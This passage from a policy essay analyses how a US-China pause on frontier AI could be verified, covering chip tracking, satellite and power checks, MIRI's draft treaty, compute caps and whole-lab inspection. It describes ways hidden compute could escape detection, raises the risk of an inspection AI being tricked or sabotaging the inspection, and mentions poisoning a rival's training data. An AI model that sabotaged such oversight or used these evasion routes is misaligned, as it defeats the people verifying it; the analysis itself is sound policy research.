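Inspectors have to catch a larger share of cheating in time if states believe that winning the race would be decisive. If losing is worth −1,000 instead of −100, they have to catch about 96%.

Verification is also easier when a violation has to be large to be dangerous. Suppose inspectors have an even chance of finding any one hidden site. A country that needs ten hidden sites to change the balance of power has about a one in a thousand chance of keeping them all secret, compared with one in two for a country that needs only one.

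Inspectors may have little time to find a secret project. If the project needs a year to succeed and the other side needs six months to restart its own, inspectors have to find it in the first six months. To catch two thirds of such projects by then, they need about a 17% chance of finding each one per month, and to catch 96% they need about 41%.

The time available also shrinks during a pause. Companies keep adding chips to serve customers, so a country that cheats in the third year has more computing power than it had in the first. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused when the pause begins, but only 5.7 months two years later. Once that time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens 19 months into the pause, deterring a cheat costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring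 would extend the agreement's life to almost 32 months, but the AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a 60-month pause.

These dates depend on assumed payoffs, so they are not a sound basis for planning. But any pause that let computing power grow would become harder to sustain over time. A treaty could slow this by limiting how many chips each country adds, and Scher and colleagues' draft would allow yearly caps on chip production for this reason.

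### Finding the chips

MIRI also published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by Scher and Thiergart (2024) of ways to check compliance. They conclude that the vast majority of methods need years of research, but that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Usable now, with gaps |
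| Satellites and electricity records | Where the large data centers are | Usable now for sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | That declared chips stay in place, or stay switched off | Usable now, if the host country agrees |
| Re-running declared jobs | That a job was what the company said it was | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Power sensors and network taps | Whether the chips' activity fits the declared jobs | Needs research |
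| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been running | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether anyone knows of hidden work | Usable now, but of unknown reliability |

The production records are useful because very few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory and follow each one to a declared data center. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this would keep new chips out of hidden sites, since nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

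Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. If each of those were as powerful as an H100, they would fill 12 data centers the size of Huawei's in Horinger. They are probably scattered among many owners, so their total is only a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site. Tracing the other chips to their owners also doesn't establish where those chips are.

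American trade pressure has pushed China toward domestic chips, which don't appear in Nvidia's sales records. To count them, the United States would also need access to Chinese factories.

Satellites can help find large data centers. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. A site of that size needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, though the building may cover only about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s is harder to spot because it can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container with no visible sign of them on the outside.

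One researcher's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. That is a single test with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody had tried to hide any of the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might be able to hide a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and they can't rule out one with 100,000, which would be bigger than Horinger.

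Electricity records have the same limits. A data center uses power steadily day and night, whereas an office uses much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also use power steadily, and the United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. They also expect developers to get better at training one model across many sites, which would make the size of any one building matter less.

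Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can count them, seal the racks and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Inspectors might eventually be able to check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server would send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within two thousandths of a second would prove that the chip was less than 300 kilometers away. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

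### Checking what the chips are doing

A camera can show that 10,000 chips are still in their racks, but not whether they are running an existing model for customers or training a new one. To check this, inspectors could have the company keep a register of every job, then pick some jobs at random, rerun them on their own computers and compare the results. They would also check that the declared jobs accounted for all the time the chips had been running, because a banned job could have run during any gap. The company would have to hand over its code and data for the reruns, so both countries would have to trust the computers used.

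A cruder method is to make the chips bad at training by slowing the connections between them. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights. For a model with three trillion weights, a single update can be terabytes in size, whereas an answer to a customer's question is a few kilobytes of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, and the technology mostly exists. The method would fail if someone found a way to train with much less communication.

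Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. Three layers are security features inside the chips that would record what each chip ran, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and each country's own intelligence work. Baker and colleagues consider only large projects, with thousands of chips running for months.

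The three verification layers that depend on people are available now, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. If each layer had an even chance of missing a violation and their failures were independent, all six layers together would miss one violation in 64, and the three available now would miss one in eight. Those three would probably do worse in practice because they could fail together, since a government that can frighten whistleblowers can also coach its scientists before an interview.

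Whistleblowing is also more likely to work when more people know the secret. If each of 200 people on a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 87%, compared with 18% for a project of 20 people. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering similar payments, along with asylum for whistleblowers' families. However, an engineer in a Chinese military laboratory would risk much more by reporting than an American banker would.

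### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' November 2025 draft uses nearly all of these methods. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer was using only approved techniques. Anyone could carry out smaller runs without approval.

Many existing models already exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Companies could keep running these models but could not give them more than 10²³ operations of post-training, which is further training of a finished model.

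Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be at a declared, monitored site. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they were, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely. Each country would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

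The draft would also restrict research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and improving AI chips. Some of this research would be illegal, and some would continue under supervision. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing diseases, would remain unrestricted.

A country that suspected a hidden site could request a "challenge inspection", which would require the host to open the site within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve the request by consensus, so the United States and China, its first two members, could each block an inspection of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter on this point because it gives the inspected country no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no country has ever requested one under that treaty.

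Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, and the draft lets each country continue its own intelligence work. But a president who thinks one hidden project could decide the race would want stronger evidence than these provide.

### How many chips, for how long

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. To reach their upper limit, a developer therefore needs

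10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁹ chip-seconds,

or about 11,600 days of work for one chip. More chips shorten the time in proportion. Other proposed treaties set the cap as high as 10²⁷, which takes a thousand times as long:

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 116 days | 317 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
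| 100,000 | 3 hours | 116 days |

The higher cap would be far easier to verify than the lower one. Someone trying to break it within four months would have to hide about 100,000 chips, which very few governments could attempt. Breaking the lower cap in the same time would take only 100 chips, which fit in a shipping container. The draft therefore sets its limit on unmonitored chips as low as 16, a limit that Scher and colleagues admit will be hard to enforce.

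A low cap also requires inspectors to account for more of the chip time at declared sites. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million hours of chip time. Under a cap of 10²⁴ operations, a banned run could take about 280,000 of those hours, or 4%, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the time to rule one out. Under a cap of 10²⁷, all 10,000 chips could complete less than 3% of a banned run in a month.

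Better algorithms would weaken either cap, as they would any fixed limit on compute. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. A treaty meant to prevent such models would have to lower its cap a thousandfold by then, and inspectors would face the task in the left-hand column of the table instead of the one in the right. The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken too. Six H100s could do next year what 16 can do now, two could do it the year after, and one could do it a year later.

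Progress doesn't always come at a steady rate. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years' progress. A similar invention could make a cap obsolete before the two governments had met to discuss lowering it.

### Limits on research

A treaty could slow this erosion by restricting the research that causes it, but research is much harder to detect than a data center. Scher cites a study of the innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had come up with about half of the innovations using less than the equivalent of eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

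Some features of research help inspectors. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a larger computer to be confident in an idea. Few people have the skills to do this research, probably tens of thousands. Scher lists 28 ways to monitor them and their work, including interviews, search warrants, sting operations and AI that reviews companies' code. Several are weak, including the polygraph, which scientists have never shown to be reliable for screening.

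Making the research illegal would stop much of it without any inspectors, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but says this is speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the operations needed for a given ability would fall by about 10% a year instead of by two thirds, and a cap could last for decades. The guess fits private companies better than a government that has decided to cheat, since that government's police wouldn't enforce the ban against it.

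Automated research could make these limits much harder to verify. A secret project staffed by AI needs fewer people, so there are fewer potential whistleblowers, and outsiders are less likely to see well-known scientists stop publishing. AI systems are also easy to copy, and small ones can run on ordinary computers. On the other hand, inspectors at a declared site can read everything an AI system writes without the legal and moral objections that monitoring a person this way would raise.

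The change would also make research harder for inspectors to detect. A company's chips mostly either train models or serve customers while people do the research, and the two uses look different. When AI does the research, it runs an existing model, just as it does to answer a customer. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it would be much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing forbidden research. They saw little sign then that existing models could contribute much, but by late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at some frontier companies.

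### Whether inspectors would be enough today

Employees of the leading AI companies called for tools to pace AI development. About a week later, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argued in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China could do this without new tools, by sending inspectors to work inside each other's leading AI companies. The paper's term for this is "whole-lab inspection".

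The inspectors could read, but not change, the company's code, internal messages, experiment logs and records of chip use. They would also walk around the data centers and question employees. Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so the main step would be to give the inspectors access. AI agents could search the records for anything suspicious.

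A common objection to verification is that a government could tamper with a chip so that it reported false information about its work. Tampering is a serious problem if inspectors have only the chip's report, but much less of one if they can also read the code, see the experiment's results and ask its author what the experiment was for.

Inspectors inside a company could also enforce rules besides limits on the total number of operations. They could check that AI agents never worked for more than a day without a person reviewing the results, or never started a training run themselves. They could forbid post-training that made a model better at AI research while allowing post-training that made it better at medicine.

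Scher and Thiergart partly support Choussat and Khoja, since they find in their survey that access can often replace technology. The main disagreement is therefore about how much access governments would accept. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to develop less intrusive tools in advance, through prize competitions, shared test hardware and one data center whose work outsiders could fully verify. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, also say that practical arrangements will need further research and testing.

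Even with full access, inspectors can see only the laboratories they know about. Choussat and Khoja suggest that the two countries could compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips each side declared, and check satellite images and electricity records. That would probably reveal a secret project with several hundred thousand chips. These checks are much less convincing for a project with 10,000, because so many chips are untraced. How much this matters depends on the rule, since 10,000 chips would take over three years to break a cap of 10²⁷ operations but would be plenty for a secret team working on better algorithms.

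For automated research at declared sites, Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing power. This would catch an attempt to train a much stronger model, but it would miss many of the ideas behind such a model if half of them need fewer than eight H100 chips. A company could collect ideas in small experiments for two years, then openly break the agreement and use them all in one large training run. The inspectors would see the run begin, but by then the other country might have only weeks to respond.

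They would probably notice some of the small experiments too, since they would be reading the company's code and messages. But if thousands of AI agents were working day and night, there would be an enormous amount to read, and the inspectors would need AI to do most of it. Scher points out that nobody should be able to trick this AI into overlooking a violation, and that the AI should not try to sabotage the inspection. Both countries would have to be satisfied on both points, which again requires technology that neither has finished building.

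### Whether lost secrets matter

The inspectors would also learn how the other country's best companies build their models. Choussat and Khoja think this would do little harm, because states can steal such secrets anyway. Employees move between companies and publish their work. Governments can bribe or threaten insiders, break into networks, or hide spyware in equipment before a company buys it. If one country raced ahead, its rival would soon copy its methods.

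There is a good deal of truth in this, since the estimates cited earlier put AI companies well below the level of security needed to stop a determined major power. But a rival could still learn much more from inspection than it already learns from spying. A spy may get one file, six months late, without knowing whether it is genuine, while an inspector would see nearly everything on the day it happened and could ask questions about it.

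Suppose, with invented numbers, that spies obtain 40% of a company's new methods after an average delay of six months, while inspectors would obtain 90% at once. Over a year, the rival would have the use of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 months' worth of secrets from spying and 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 from inspection. Inspection would then give away more than four times as much. For the two to cost about the same, espionage would have to be nearly perfect. If it were, each government would already know what the other's laboratories were doing and would have less need of inspectors. (It would still have some need, because a government that accuses its rival on the basis of stolen files may expose its spies.)

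The kind of secret also matters. A training method may become public within a year or two whatever a company does, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model immediately. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to develop security standards for weights and test them in a government facility, which makes sense only if it thinks companies can still protect their weights. Whole-lab inspection doesn't require companies to hand over weights, but it would be easier for people with physical access to the machines to take them.

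During a pause, Choussat and Khoja's argument is stronger than it first appears. If neither country may train a better model, knowing how to train one has no immediate use, but it would become valuable once the agreement ended. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower still six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Learning the leader's methods would probably have a similar effect, because it would speed up the follower's own research. So inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they could also leave less time to respond to it.

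Inspectors might also learn how to damage what they inspect. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if one country refused inspections, the other could slow its progress by poisoning its training data or attacking its chips with something like Stuxnet. A former inspector would know which systems to attack. This is the trade-off between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Choussat and Khoja cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads by hand. But those inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build better ones, whereas inspectors who read an AI laboratory's logs would learn how to build better AI.

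As with a testing agreement, Washington would also give up more than Beijing, because American companies keep more information secret. A president who thought a lead of a few months could be decisive would find that very hard to accept, but one who mainly feared losing control of AI might consider the trade fair.

A narrower limit, such as a cap of 10²⁷ operations, would need less access. Inspectors could check it by counting chips at the largest data centers and examining a sample of large computing jobs, without reading anyone's messages or following every experiment. The two countries could probably begin these inspections within about a year of deciding to. A ban on automated AI research would require inspecting nearly the whole lab, but people who expect the winner of the race to gain a decisive advantage would have more reason to want their rival to keep this limit than any other.
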